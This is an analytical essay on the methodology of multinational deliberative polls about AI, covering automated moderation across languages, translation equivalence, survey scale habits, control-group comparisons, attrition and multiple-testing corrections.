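A 45-second timer works the same way in any language, but much of the moderating software doesn't, because it relies on live transcription. The platform uses the transcript to estimate whether a contribution is toxic or off-topic and which arguments the group has covered. Transcription errors therefore carry over into these estimates.

Suppose that in one language, the software transcribes 90% of insults correctly and the toxicity score flags 80% of those. The software then catches 72% of insults. If the figures in another language are 70% and 60%, it catches only 42%. The logs could then show fewer insults in rooms using the second language even if people there were ruder.

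Speakers who mix languages, as many Indians do with Hindi and English, are likely to be harder to transcribe. The lab upgraded its speech recognition in April 2025, so organizers should be careful when comparing transcripts from the 2024 poll with those from 2025.

The platform also has a list of forbidden words for each language, but countries that share a language can use the same word differently. In Spain, *coger* is the ordinary verb for catching a bus, while in Argentina it is a vulgar word for sex. A filter based on Argentine usage would flag a Spaniard who mentioned catching a bus, and one based on Spanish usage would miss an Argentine insult. English raises the same problem in a poll that includes India, Nigeria and South Africa.

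When the software flags someone, it asks the other people in the room to vote on the report and sends the result to human supervisors, who can message the person, suspend their right to speak or block them from the platform. Involving humans is a sensible safeguard against software mistakes, but a false alarm still makes the room judge someone who did nothing wrong. Supervisors also have to understand the language well enough to tell an insult from a joke, so a poll as large as the one in 2022 needs supervisors for many languages.

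Speaking prompts need more than a literal translation. The moderator can use up to 20 prompt texts in each language. In one English version, it tells the participant by name that they haven't spoken for a while and that the group would like to hear what they think. In German, the translator has to choose between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, and a message that sounds friendly to a student may sound like a reprimand to a retired judge. If the transcript is poor, the moderator may also prompt people to discuss an argument they have just finished discussing.

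When time runs out, the software automatically submits a half-written question if it meets a minimum length, which varies by language. The lab changed the minimum for some languages in February 2026. If the minimum had been too high in one of those languages, slower typists would have lost questions that the software would have kept in English.

Early pilots pointed to rooms of 8 to 15 people, but Gelauff and colleagues now think the best size depends on culture, demographics and topic. In a country where younger people rarely contradict their elders in public, a smaller room might help them speak up, or it might make disagreement feel more personal. Organizers could test this by assigning people in each country to rooms of 8 or 14 and comparing who speaks.

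A poll in several languages should test its listening software in a similar way. Before the event, native speakers of each language could read aloud the same set of harmless and abusive sentences, adapted to each country. Organizers could then count how many of each the software flagged, and adjust the thresholds or assign more supervisors where it performs badly.

### Whether people accept software as a moderator

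In the wearables poll, 20% of American participants (about 64 of 319) agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The software follows the same neutrality rules as a human moderator, so it has little opportunity to argue for a position. Prompts that quoted an argument could not have caused the suspicion either, because they did not appear in November 2025.

Participants may have been thinking of the choice of arguments on the screen, the videos or the reminders to move on. Some may simply have doubted that a discussion sponsored by Meta would be neutral. The survey didn't ask what gave them the impression, and no group had a human moderator for comparison. A follow-up question would be easy to add, and asking it in every country would show whether suspicion of the platform rises with suspicion of the sponsor.

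Some people will reject software before they try it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found an "AI penalty" among Germans in an experiment where each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. The survey randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans. Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when a task was attributed to AI, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower, with an average of 4.16.

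The differences were modest but concentrated among people who saw little benefit or much risk in AI. People enthusiastic about AI showed little or no penalty. Respondents particularly disliked AI that summarized, structured or highlighted arguments, but minded AI fact-checking much less. The Stanford platform avoids summaries, although its prompts about neglected arguments come close to highlighting.

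None of the respondents had experienced the AI they were judging, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that experience might make people more favorable. A clear majority of the Finns who used the platform were satisfied, but as a group they were less satisfied than people who had a human moderator, so experience doesn't seem to remove the penalty entirely.

The German pattern could be a problem for an international poll, because attitudes to AI differ between countries. Before deliberating, 77.2% of Nigerian participants in the 2024 poll thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of Americans in the 2025 wearables poll. If enthusiasm for AI makes people in every country more comfortable with an automated moderator, Nigerians may speak more freely on the platform than Americans, even under the same rules.

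It might help to tell people what the moderator does. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls the platform "AI-assisted" because the group votes on matters such as when to move on. Someone who reads "AI will moderate your discussion" in an invitation may picture a machine that judges what they say. A plainer description would mention a visible queue, a 45-second timer and a human supervisor who can step in. Organizers could send each description to a random half of the people they invite and see whether the plainer one brings in more people who distrust AI.

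## Whether answers mean the same across languages and political systems

After the last discussion, each participant gives their opinion as a number. In the October 2024 poll on AI agents, people in five countries answered in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, under governments that differ widely in how they treat critics. Anyone who compares a 7 from Turkey with a 7 from South Africa assumes that both represent the same amount of support and that both people felt free to answer differently.

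### More than an accurate translation

A question has measurement equivalence if people who hold the same opinion give the same answer to it, whatever their language or country. This requires an accurate translation, but accuracy doesn't guarantee it. A Turkish translator could reasonably render "agent" as *ajan*, which makes many Turks think of a spy. The Arabic *ʿamīl* can mean a customer or someone who works for a foreign power. A proposal that an agent should remember your habits is much less attractive to people who take "agent" to mean a spy.

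The situation a question describes can also differ between countries. One topic in 2024 was whether an agent may help a user with a real-life relationship. The question may be easy to translate, but someone whose family will help choose their spouse may picture a different kind of help than someone who uses dating apps.

Organizers sometimes check a translation by having a second person translate it back into English. This would not catch the first problem, because *ajan* comes back as "agent". The European Social Survey, which covers about 30 countries, uses team translation instead. Two translators work independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the result on a small number of people before the survey and records its decisions. In a good pretest, interviewers ask people to explain the question in their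 own words, so they can quickly detect the fault if someone mentions spying.

In a deliberative poll, the briefing materials, videos and speaking prompts must mean the same in every language, as must the survey. A good briefing can explain a badly translated word, but participants answer the first survey before they see the briefing. If Turkish participants took "agent" to mean a spy in the first survey and a piece of software in the second, support would rise although nobody had changed their mind about software.

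### Habits in using a scale

Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. Others favor the ends of a scale, or avoid them. Survey researchers have found that these habits vary between countries, with more agreement and more extreme answers in much of Latin America than in northern Europe, for example. The habits also vary with education and with the question, so organizers cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from each country's results.

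Answers in the 2023 chatbot poll might reflect such a habit. Chang and colleagues list 34 statements for which participants rated their support from 0 to 10. Before deliberating, Brazilians had the highest average of the four countries on 24 of them. Their average across all 34 was 6.5, compared with 5.8 or 5.9 in the other countries. They gave the most support both to chatbots that may give offensive answers and to chatbots that are inoffensive by default.

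The Brazilian answers to one pair of proposals look especially suspicious. Before deliberating, 53.5% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to draw on the user's national organizations regardless of their human rights records, and 53.4% wanted this only if the organizations' perspectives were consistent with human rights. In Germany, the figures were 28.3% and 57.5%. Many Brazilians may have agreed with the wording that both proposals shared and paid little attention to the condition. After deliberation, the Brazilian figures moved apart, to 43.7% and 61.3%, which suggests that discussion made people read the condition more carefully.

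But before deliberating, Brazilians were the least likely of the four publics to agree with five of the same survey's eight general statements about AI. Only 51.2% agreed that chatbots save companies time and resources, compared with 74.9% of Germans. A general habit of agreeing would have raised these figures too. Brazilians may really be more favorable to chatbots, or they may agree more readily with statements about what should happen than with statements about what is true.

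Organizers could better distinguish between these explanations by including a few pairs of directly opposed statements. Someone who gives an 8 to both "Memory should be on by default" and "Memory should be off by default" is giving high ratings out of habit rather than expressing an opinion about memory.

### What a before-and-after comparison removes

A simple model shows how far these habits can distort a result:

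answer = a + b × opinion

Here, opinion is what a person really thinks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The number a raises or lowers every answer, as a habit of agreeing would, and b stretches or compresses the differences between answers. Suppose real opinion moves from 5 to 7 in four countries whose people use the scale differently.

| How people use the scale | a | b | Answer before | Answer after | Change |
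|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the designers intended | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| They agree readily | 2 | 1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| They favor the extremes | −2 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| They avoid the extremes | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Subtracting the first answer from the second removes a, because it is the same both times:

(a + b × 7) − (a + b × 5) = b × 2

The second country therefore shows the correct change even though both of its answers are 2 points too high. But the change still depends on b. The last two countries report changes of 2.8 and 1.0, and a reader would conclude that deliberation had nearly three times as much effect in one as in the other. Subtracting the control group's change does not solve this, because people in the control group have the same habits as others in their country.

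The scale also ends at 10. In the country where people agree readily, someone whose opinion is an 8 already answers 10 in the first survey, so their answer cannot rise when their opinion does. This ceiling effect makes deliberation look weaker wherever support starts high. Percentages have a similar limit. In 2023, the share of participants with a positive view of AI rose by 4.1 points in Brazil and 4.6 in Germany. However, Brazil started at 77.6% and could rise by only 22.4 points, while Germany could rise by 43.6. Brazil's increase was 18% of the largest possible and Germany's was 11%, so Brazil ranks first by this measure.

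The lab reports the share of people above 5 alongside the averages, but this does not remove the upward shift in the second country's answers either. Someone there whose real opinion is a 4 answers 6 and is counted as a supporter.

A company can still learn a lot from each country separately. If people use the scale in the same way for every proposal, a and b cannot change which proposal comes first. In all four countries, for example, ratings for the use of past conversations rose with each added protection, and a national habit in using the scale would not change that order. Such habits might, however, explain the difference between Brazil's 8.27 and the United States' 7.50 for the version with the most protection.

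To compare countries directly, organizers could ask all participants to place the same invented people on the scale. The survey might describe Amina, who would accept an agent with a memory but has some doubts, and Paul, who wants one as soon as possible. Suppose participants in country A put Amina at 6 and Paul at 9, while those in country B put them at 7 and 8.5. The same difference takes up 3 points in A and 1.5 in B, so B's b is half as large. An opinion rated x in A would be rated 4 + 0.5x in B. This works only if participants in both countries understand the descriptions in the same way, so translators have to be as careful with the descriptions as with the proposals.

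Researchers can also test for equivalence statistically if several questions measure the same attitude. To compare changes across countries, they need equal values of b, which is how much an answer shifts with the attitude. To compare averages, they also need equal values of a, the answer expected when the attitude is at zero. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab already measures positive views of AI by combining three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life, and could run the test on those. A proposal that participants rate with a single question doesn't provide enough information for the test.

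### The five-country poll of October 2024

The 2024 poll is the hardest case among the AI polls, with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Its nineteen proposals covered how agents are personalized and how they interact with users. CDDRL and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describe the main results.

| Subject | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
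| Memory | Users actively choose what the agent remembers |
| Reminders | The agent reminds users that it can personalize their experience |
| Tasks | The agent is open with users about the tasks it completes |
| Preparation | Users learn about AI before they use it |
| Unclear requests | The agent asks a clarifying question before producing an answer |
| Emotions | The agent tells users when it is picking up emotional cues and responding in a humanlike way |
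| Relationships | The agent helps more openly, with the other person informed |
| Culture | Agents adapt to a culture or region instead of being standardized |

Participants were generally positive about agents but less comfortable with an agent that completes tasks on its own without making this clear. They became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive, and more likely to agree that agents help people be creative. Ratings did not differ consistently by gender. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% between the two surveys.

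These summaries combine the countries, so they do not show whether a proposal was equally popular in Turkey and India. The lab later published national figures for one question, on whether AI has a positive impact on the participant's life. The last column below shows the change divided by the distance left to 100%.

| Country | Before | After | Change in points | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
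| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | 11.5 | 50% |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | 11.8 | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | 8.4 | 34% |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | 11.8 | 41% |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | 1.1 | 3% |

A ceiling effect could explain why Saudi Arabia rose somewhat less than India, but not South Africa's result, because South Africa started lowest and had the most room to rise. Scale habits are also an unconvincing explanation, because South Africans would need a very small b for a change of opinion as large as Nigeria's to appear as one point. South Africa probably differed in its sample, its discussions or its people's experience of AI.

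### English-only rooms in Nigeria and South Africa

Participants in Nigeria and South Africa both deliberated in English, so translation cannot explain the gap of almost 25 points between their final responses to the same text. Participants from each country deliberated separately, according to CDDRL.

However, a poll held in English reaches a different part of each population. Most Nigerians grow up speaking Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or one of several hundred other languages, and many use Nigerian Pidgin in daily life. In South Africa's 2022 census, fewer than one in ten people spoke English most often at home. Many more people in both countries speak it as a second language, but those who can debate in it for a weekend are likely to be more educated and more urban than the rest. Weighting by education corrects only part of this, because a Zulu speaker who left school early but is comfortable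 in English may have quite different experiences from one who left school early and isn't.

Language also affects people who do attend. A 45-second turn is short for someone searching for words, and a participant who follows the discussion well may still leave the talking to fluent speakers. In the survey, a long proposal with an "unless" or "regardless" near the end is harder to read in a second language. If participants miss the condition, two proposals with different safeguards will get similar ratings, as happened with the Brazilians' first answers on human rights.

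Goyal and colleagues note that the technology allows for more languages, since organizers can assign participants to rooms by language preference. The obstacles are translating the materials and getting transcription to work in each language.

South Africa would be a good place to measure how much using English changes the results. Organizers could recruit people who speak both Zulu and English well and randomly assign them to deliberate and answer in one of the two. Any difference beyond chance would come from the language, since the groups would otherwise be alike. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 3 points in their ratings, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem. A separate group of people who speak only Zulu would show which opinions are missed when deliberations are held in English.

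### Whether people say what they think

A question that means the same in every country still fails if people are afraid to answer it honestly. Saudi courts have imposed long prison sentences for social media posts, so a Saudi participant has good reason to be careful about criticizing the authorities in front of strangers. People everywhere may also adjust their answers to please whoever is asking. Both pressures affect survey answers differently from what people say in group discussions.

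| Pressure | In the survey | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of authorities | People may doubt that their answers will stay confidential. | Strangers can hear them, and the platform transcribes what they say. |
| Wish to please | People may favor the sponsor's products or praise the event. | People may agree with the group or avoid offending an older participant. |

Participants' answers may be confidential, but they are not anonymous. In 2023, volunteers had to let YouGov pass their email addresses to the Stanford lab, which needed them to register participants on the platform. The lab may protect this information well, but a frightened person has to trust that it does. Outsiders may also be listening to the discussion. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers digital participation, observed the October 2023 event by invitation. It describes a discussion in which one participant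 had no objection to romantic relationships with AI as long as users were informed, and brought up the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy but thought it might do less harm than prostitution.

Some people will evidently speak frankly about intimate matters in front of an observer, but a Saudi or Turkish participant might not be as frank about the government. The American participants in the 2025 wearables poll openly doubted the government's motives and competence when they discussed who should regulate AI glasses. If no participant in another country voiced such doubts, a researcher would have to work out whether people trusted the government or were keeping quiet.

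Most of the 2024 topics carry little political risk. Few people would fear arrest for saying they want an agent to ask clarifying questions. Memory and cultural adaptation are more sensitive. The authorities might demand what an agent has stored, and preferring a standardized agent could sound disloyal to the nation or its religion. Fear is therefore a better reason to doubt the result on cultural adaptation than the one on clarifying questions.

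Survey researchers use list experiments for such cases. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot this week", and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that the government reads what people tell AI agents." If the two groups average 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can't tell which people those are, except in the rare case where someone agrees with all of the statements or none. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about half of the people who have this worry are hiding it.

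A list experiment needs a large sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, 4,000 respondents would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The 2024 participants and control group together averaged fewer than 400 people per country, which would give a margin of about 18 points. A list experiment therefore belongs in the first survey, before most people drop out. YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people per country for the 2023 poll, so that poll could have included one at little extra cost. Chang and colleagues and the lab's report on the wearables poll describe only direct questions.

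Comparing rates of refusals and "don't know" answers is a simpler way to check for self-censorship. If people are afraid, they should avoid sensitive questions more often than harmless ones. In the wearables poll, 10.6% of Americans initially gave no opinion on whether governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public. The figure was 9.9% for companies and 10.6% for the AI assistant, so the results show no sign that Americans avoided the question about government. The lab could run the same comparison for Saudi Arabia and Turkey with the data it has. It could also compare the discussion transcripts with the surveys. If people praised official sources aloud but rated them poorly in private, they were probably censoring themselves in the discussions.

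### When "don't know" disappears

A fall in "don't know" answers can also make a change of opinion look larger than it was. After deliberation, opposition among Americans to glasses that always record and automatically choose what to capture was 18 points higher. That rise equals the combined fall in the shares who gave no opinion (9.4 points), were in the middle (6.4) and were in support (2.2).

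A person who had no opinion and now opposes the idea has learned something, and the poll is partly meant to produce such opinions, but she hasn't changed her mind. The published totals don't show how many people moved from one particular answer to another. If the people who stopped saying "don't know" split the same way as those who had an opinion at the start, they account for about 6 of the 18 points. The other 12 would come from people who changed sides or left the middle.

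Removing the "don't know" answers from both surveys is a rough way to adjust for this. The table shows the results of doing so for four proposals from the same poll.

| Proposal on AI glasses | Answer counted | Change among all participants | Change among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always process and decide what to capture | Oppose | +18.0 | +12.6 |
| Ask the wearer's permission first | Support | +4.7 | −0.4 |
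| Capture only on command | Support | +13.0 | +6.6 |
| People decide for themselves how to use glasses in public | Support | +8.7 | +2.8 |

The main conclusion about user control holds up well, but the apparent gain for asking permission disappears, and the gain for letting people decide in public mostly does too. Average ratings for both proposals barely changed, and neither change was statistically significant.

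Countries also differ in how readily people admit to having no opinion. Chang and colleagues report the share of "don't know" answers for nine proposals on past conversations, online activity and predictability. The averages are below.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| After deliberation | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

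Support could therefore rise in three of these countries, but not in Brazil, just because more people answered. The difference also affects comparisons between countries within a single survey. Before deliberation, 52.0% of Brazilians and 42.3% of Germans agreed that chatbots meant for amusement should favor edgy answers over inoffensive ones. Among people with an opinion, the figures were 55.4% and 52.4%, so two-thirds of the apparent national difference came from Germans who did not know.

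### A rating that was not a rating

In the 2023 poll, the item on whether chatbots should tell users that they are talking to a bot averaged between 2.2 and 2.6 in every country. Chang and colleagues describe the item in one place as a rating from 0 to 10, and on that scale these averages would mean that people strongly oppose telling users. Elsewhere in their report, they describe it as a choice between four frequencies. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5, with "don't know" as 5, reproduces the participants' published averages in all four countries, before and after deliberation.

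| Answer | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time the chatbot responds | 1 | 33.6% | 19.1% |
| Periodically | 2 | 27.2% | 36.6% |
| When the user first registers | 3 | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Unnecessary | 4 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Don't know | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 2.18 | 2.33 |

After deliberation, more than nine in ten participants in every country wanted chatbots to tell users at least once, so what looked like opposition was near-unanimous support. The American average rose significantly as Americans moved away from a notice with every response and toward less frequent ones. A reader who mistook this for a support scale would wrongly conclude that Americans had become more enthusiastic about telling users.

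Treating "don't know" as the highest number adds another error. The Spanish average rose by 0.09, but among people who chose a frequency it rose by 0.19. A fall in "don't know" answers hid half of the change. Similar averages can also come from different opinions. After deliberation, Brazil and Spain averaged 2.38 and 2.51, yet 27% of Brazilians and only 6% of Spaniards wanted a notice every time. For this question, the lab should drop the average and report the percentages, as it already does in the main part of the report.

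### Comparing one year with another

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares positive views of AI from three years of polls in one table and concludes that Americans have become more pessimistic. It reports a 9.7-point fall, from 54.4% after deliberation in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025, but those figures differ by 7.2 points. The text attributes the 2025 figure to the Industry-Wide Forum, while the heading above it lists the wearables poll. Meta lists these as separate events with separate samples, so the wrong number may have come from the other poll.

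Even the correct difference of 7.2 points may be due to chance. With 393 Americans in 2023 and 319 in 2025, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.4 points, and weighting makes it wider. The answers given before deliberation are better evidence of a trend, because neither group had yet read its briefing, and one briefing was about chatbots while the other was about wearables. Before deliberation, the figure fell from 49.8% to 38.2%. That drop of 11.6 points is hard to explain by chance, though the two samples may still have differed in ways that weighting did not correct.

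Comparing countries across years is harder still. The lab ranks Nigeria as the most optimistic country and the United States as the most pessimistic by comparing a 2024 poll on agents with a 2025 poll on glasses. The gap is about 40 points in both surveys, far more than the American figures moved between 2023 and 2025, so Nigerians are very probably more optimistic than Americans. Smaller gaps are less reliable. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose in all four countries, by up to 10.6 points in Spain. In 2024, agreement with a similar statement about AI fell. The countries, technology, briefing and wording had all changed, and any of these changes could be responsible.

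To measure a trend, the lab would need to ask a few questions in exactly the same words in every poll, before any briefing, and return to at least some of the same countries. Until then, results that recur despite differences between the polls are more informative than small changes between years. One such result is the preference for culturally adapted agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in India and the United States shared this preference, and that they wanted users to tell the agent about their culture directly rather than have it guess from their location or language.

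## What the control group shows

Opinions of AI can shift between a poll's two surveys because a scandal breaks, a new product comes out or the first survey gets people thinking. If participants end up more worried about their data, organizers use the control group to estimate how much more worried they would have been anyway.

### Subtracting the control group's change

The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

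effect = (participants' average after − participants' average before) − (control group's average after − control group's average before)

In 2023, Chang and colleagues measured the effect on 36 proposals in each of the four countries by subtracting the control group's change in average rating from the participants' change. The largest effect was in Brazil, on the proposal that chatbots use past conversations even if the user is not informed. Participants' average rating fell by 1.058 points, while the control group's rose by 0.09, so the effect was −1.058 − 0.09 = −1.148 points.

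The table applies the same calculation to this proposal in all four countries.

| Country | Participants, before → after | Change | Control group, before → after | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.06 | 5.75 → 5.85 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.91 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.70 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.97 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

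Participants' support changed almost as much in Germany as in Brazil. But Germans who stayed at home also became less supportive, by half as much as those who attended. After subtracting that change, the German effect is less than half the size of the Brazilian one and is not statistically significant.

The method assumes that without the event, both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. The groups don't have to start from the same rating, since the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows what the participants would have thought if they had stayed at home. Random assignment makes the assumption reasonable, and Goyal and colleagues, who analyzed the same poll, state that the two groups were randomly assigned. But the random assignment covered everyone YouGov put in a group, and many of them never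 reached the second survey.

An effect can also come mostly from the control group. One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. German participants' support for it fell by 0.12 points, while the control group's fell by 0.57, which gives a significant effect of +0.45. A reader who saw only that number would think deliberation had increased Germans' support.

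### Thirty effects in 144 comparisons

An effect is significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the event had no effect. Chang and colleagues report seven significant effects in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That makes 30 in 144 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven. The event evidently changed some opinions, but up to a quarter of the 30 effects may be due to chance, and the asterisks in the published table don't show which ones.

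Two of the 30 effects are on the question of when chatbots should tell users they are talking to a bot, which participants did not rate on the support scale. Without that question, there are 28 effects in 140 comparisons.

Counting the asterisks in the report's other tables shows how much the control group matters.

| Number of proposals, out of 36 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
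|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings changed significantly | 12 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| Control group's ratings changed significantly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| The two changes differed significantly | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| The two changes differed at the 1% level | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| The groups already differed before the event | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 19 |

Spain's nine is probably too low, because three of its larger changes, all on past conversations, have no asterisk.

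Comparison with the control group reduces the number of significant changes most in the American results. Participants there changed their ratings significantly on 16 proposals, but on only four did their change differ significantly from the control group's. Even if there were no real effect in any of 36 independent comparisons, four or more would come out significant about one time in ten. Answers to similar questions tend to move together, which makes four or more false positives more likely.

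The event may still have affected the other American ratings. The control group's answers are noisy too, and subtracting them adds that noise to the result. In 2023, an effect generally had to reach about half a point to be significant, so the poll would miss a true effect of that size about half the time. American support for humanlike chatbots that don't inform the user fell by 0.54 among participants and 0.12 in the control group. The difference of 0.42 could easily be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

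Statisticians have stricter tests for a long list of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, for example, aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects below a chosen limit, such as 5%. It ranks all 144 p-values (a p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the event did nothing) from smallest to largest. The fourth smallest has to be below 5% × 4/144, or 0.0014. Four effects have p-values under 0.001, so all four pass:

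- Brazilians turned against the use of past conversations without informing the user.
- Spaniards became more favorable to their use if the user is informed.
- Spaniards also became more favorable if the user can access and delete the history as well.
- Germans became more favorable to chatbots that rely mainly on national organizations for information.

Another six effects are significant at the 1% level and might pass, depending on their exact p-values. The 20 that reach only the 5% level almost certainly would not. The lab could settle this by publishing the p-values.

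### What the four countries have in common

Comparing the four separate polls is another way to tell real effects from chance. A result that appears in several countries is less likely to be a fluke, even if it is uncertain in each country alone.

Only two proposals had significant effects in three countries, and both concern the use of past conversations. Brazilian, Spanish and American participants became less favorable to using past conversations without informing the user, and more favorable to using them if the user is informed and can access and delete the history. The German effects were in the same direction but not significant. The effects averaged −0.67 and +0.60 points across the four countries. A company could reasonably treat these as the best-supported effects of the 2023 poll.

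Weaker effects can also be informative if they agree across countries. If deliberation had no effect, each country's estimated effect would be about as likely to be positive as negative, and all four would have the same sign for about one proposal in eight, or four or five of the 36. All four had the same sign for ten proposals, including proposals to use online activity only with permission and to give standardized responses that don't rely on user data. Because many of the proposals are closely related, this evidence is only suggestive.

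For two other proposals, the effects were significant but went in opposite directions in different countries. On the proposal about secret help with relationships, the effect was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany, although participants in both countries became less supportive. The signs differ because the control group became more supportive in Brazil and much less supportive in Germany.

The second disagreement looks more genuine. It concerns whether chatbots should draw on international organizations even when this conflicts with local or national perspectives. Support fell by 0.72 among Brazilian participants and rose by 0.31 among Spanish participants, while it fell by less than 0.2 in both control groups. Brazilians started at 7.49 and Spaniards at 5.97, so discussion may have moved each public away from an unusually strong or weak starting position. Pooling the results would have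 hidden both effects because they nearly cancel out.

### When different people drop out of each group

Of the people invited to deliberate in 2023, 39% appear in the analysis, compared with 74% of the control group, a gap known as differential attrition. Participants had to give up part of a weekend, while the control group only had to fill in another questionnaire, so the two groups probably lost different kinds of people.

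Dropout matters if the people who remain would have changed differently from those who left, even without the event. Suppose half of the volunteers in each group follow AI news. Among those invited, 60% of the news followers and 18% of the others attend and finish, or 39% overall. In the control group, 80% and 68% finish, or 74% overall. News followers then make up 77% of participants but only 54% of the control group members who finish. If a news story raises news followers' ratings by 0.6 points, the average rises by 0.46 among participants and 0.32 in the control group. The difference of 0.14 points would look like an effect of the event, even though the event did nothing.

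An error of 0.14 could push a borderline result over the threshold, but it could not explain the −1.15 in Brazil. To produce that result with the same dropout rates, the news followers would have had to move by five points. Weighting also helps if the people who drop out differ from those who stay in age, gender or education, though it can't correct for interest in the news.

The lab could largely avoid the problem by surveying everyone it invited. In 2023 it sent the second survey to the whole control group, but only to those invitees who had attended. If it surveyed the absentees too, it could compare the two groups as YouGov originally assigned them and then calculate:

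effect on people who attend = (average change among everyone invited − average change in the control group) ÷ share of those invited who attended

For example, an effect of −1.15 among the 32% of invited Brazilians who took part would appear as a difference of about −0.36 between all invitees and the control group. Dividing −0.36 by 0.32 gives roughly the original effect. This method assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who don't attend, and it needs many more people. With the 2023 numbers, the margin of error for one country would more than double, so the method would mostly be useful for effects averaged over all four countries.

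### Gaps that close without any help

In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. Chance would produce about two. The gaps are as large as many of the effects the lab is trying to measure, though Chang and colleagues consider them small and only one exceeds a full point.

Gaps that arise by chance tend to shrink by themselves, which statisticians call regression to the mean. People's answers vary a little from one day to the next. If many people in one group happen to give an unusually low answer in the first survey, many of them will give a more typical answer in the second. The group's average then rises even though nobody's settled opinion has changed.

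Five of the eight significant German effects went in the direction that would close a significant starting gap between participants and the control group. Three of the four significant American effects also went in the direction that would close a starting gap, but only one of those gaps was significant. For two of the American effects, both groups ended at the same average rating. The participants' average for letting chatbots cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets rose from 6.41 to 6.76, while the control group's fell from 6.96 to 6.76. For access to the chat history and the right to delete it, the participants' average rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group's barely changed, from 7.49 to 7.50.

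A simple adjustment shows how much this could matter:

adjusted effect = gap after − r × gap before

Each gap is the participants' average minus the control group's, and r is the share of a chance gap in the first survey that usually remains in the second. Difference-in-differences assumes that the whole gap would have remained (r = 1), while the last column below assumes that half of it would have (r = 0.5).

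| Country and proposal | Gap before | Gap after | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted effect if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: limit chatbots to friendly companionship | +0.64 | +0.21 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Germany: allow any use, including romance, if users are informed | −1.06 | −0.45 | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Germany: allow secret help with relationships | −0.72 | −0.27 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Germany: give tradeoffs from the country where the chatbot was made | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.51 | +0.34 |
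| Germany: rely mainly on national organizations | −0.70 | +0.31 | +1.01 | +0.66 |
| United States: cite only peer-reviewed science or major press | −0.55 | 0.00 | +0.55 | +0.28 |
| United States: use past conversations with access and deletion | −0.51 | 0.00 | +0.51 | +0.26 |
| Brazil: use past conversations without informing the user | −0.67 | −1.83 | −1.15 | −1.50 |

The first three German effects nearly disappear. The one on national organizations shrinks but remains substantial. The Brazilian effect grows because the groups there moved further apart, although chance would have brought them closer together.

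The adjustment is right only if the starting gaps are accidental, and in Germany they may not be. German participants trusted peer-reviewed science and bodies such as the World Health Organization more than the control group did. They were also warier of romance with chatbots and of the use of their online activity. These differences fit together, which suggests that the event attracted a somewhat different kind of German, perhaps with more university education. The German weighting could not correct for this. Lasting differences between groups don't shrink the way accidental ones do, and four of the 13 German gaps widened.

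For the romance proposal, the effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on why the groups differed. Organizers could publish both estimates and rely only on conclusions that hold under both. They could also pair volunteers with similar first answers and send one of each pair to the event. Pairing would prevent most accidental gaps between the groups, but not those that arise when people drop out.

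### People in the same room are not independent

Chang and colleagues use t-tests, which treat each participant's change of opinion as independent evidence. But people in the same room heard the same speakers. If a woman describes how a chatbot revealed her illness to her family, everyone else in the room may become warier of chatbot memory. Because their changes partly reflect one story, ten people from that room provide less evidence than ten people from ten different rooms.

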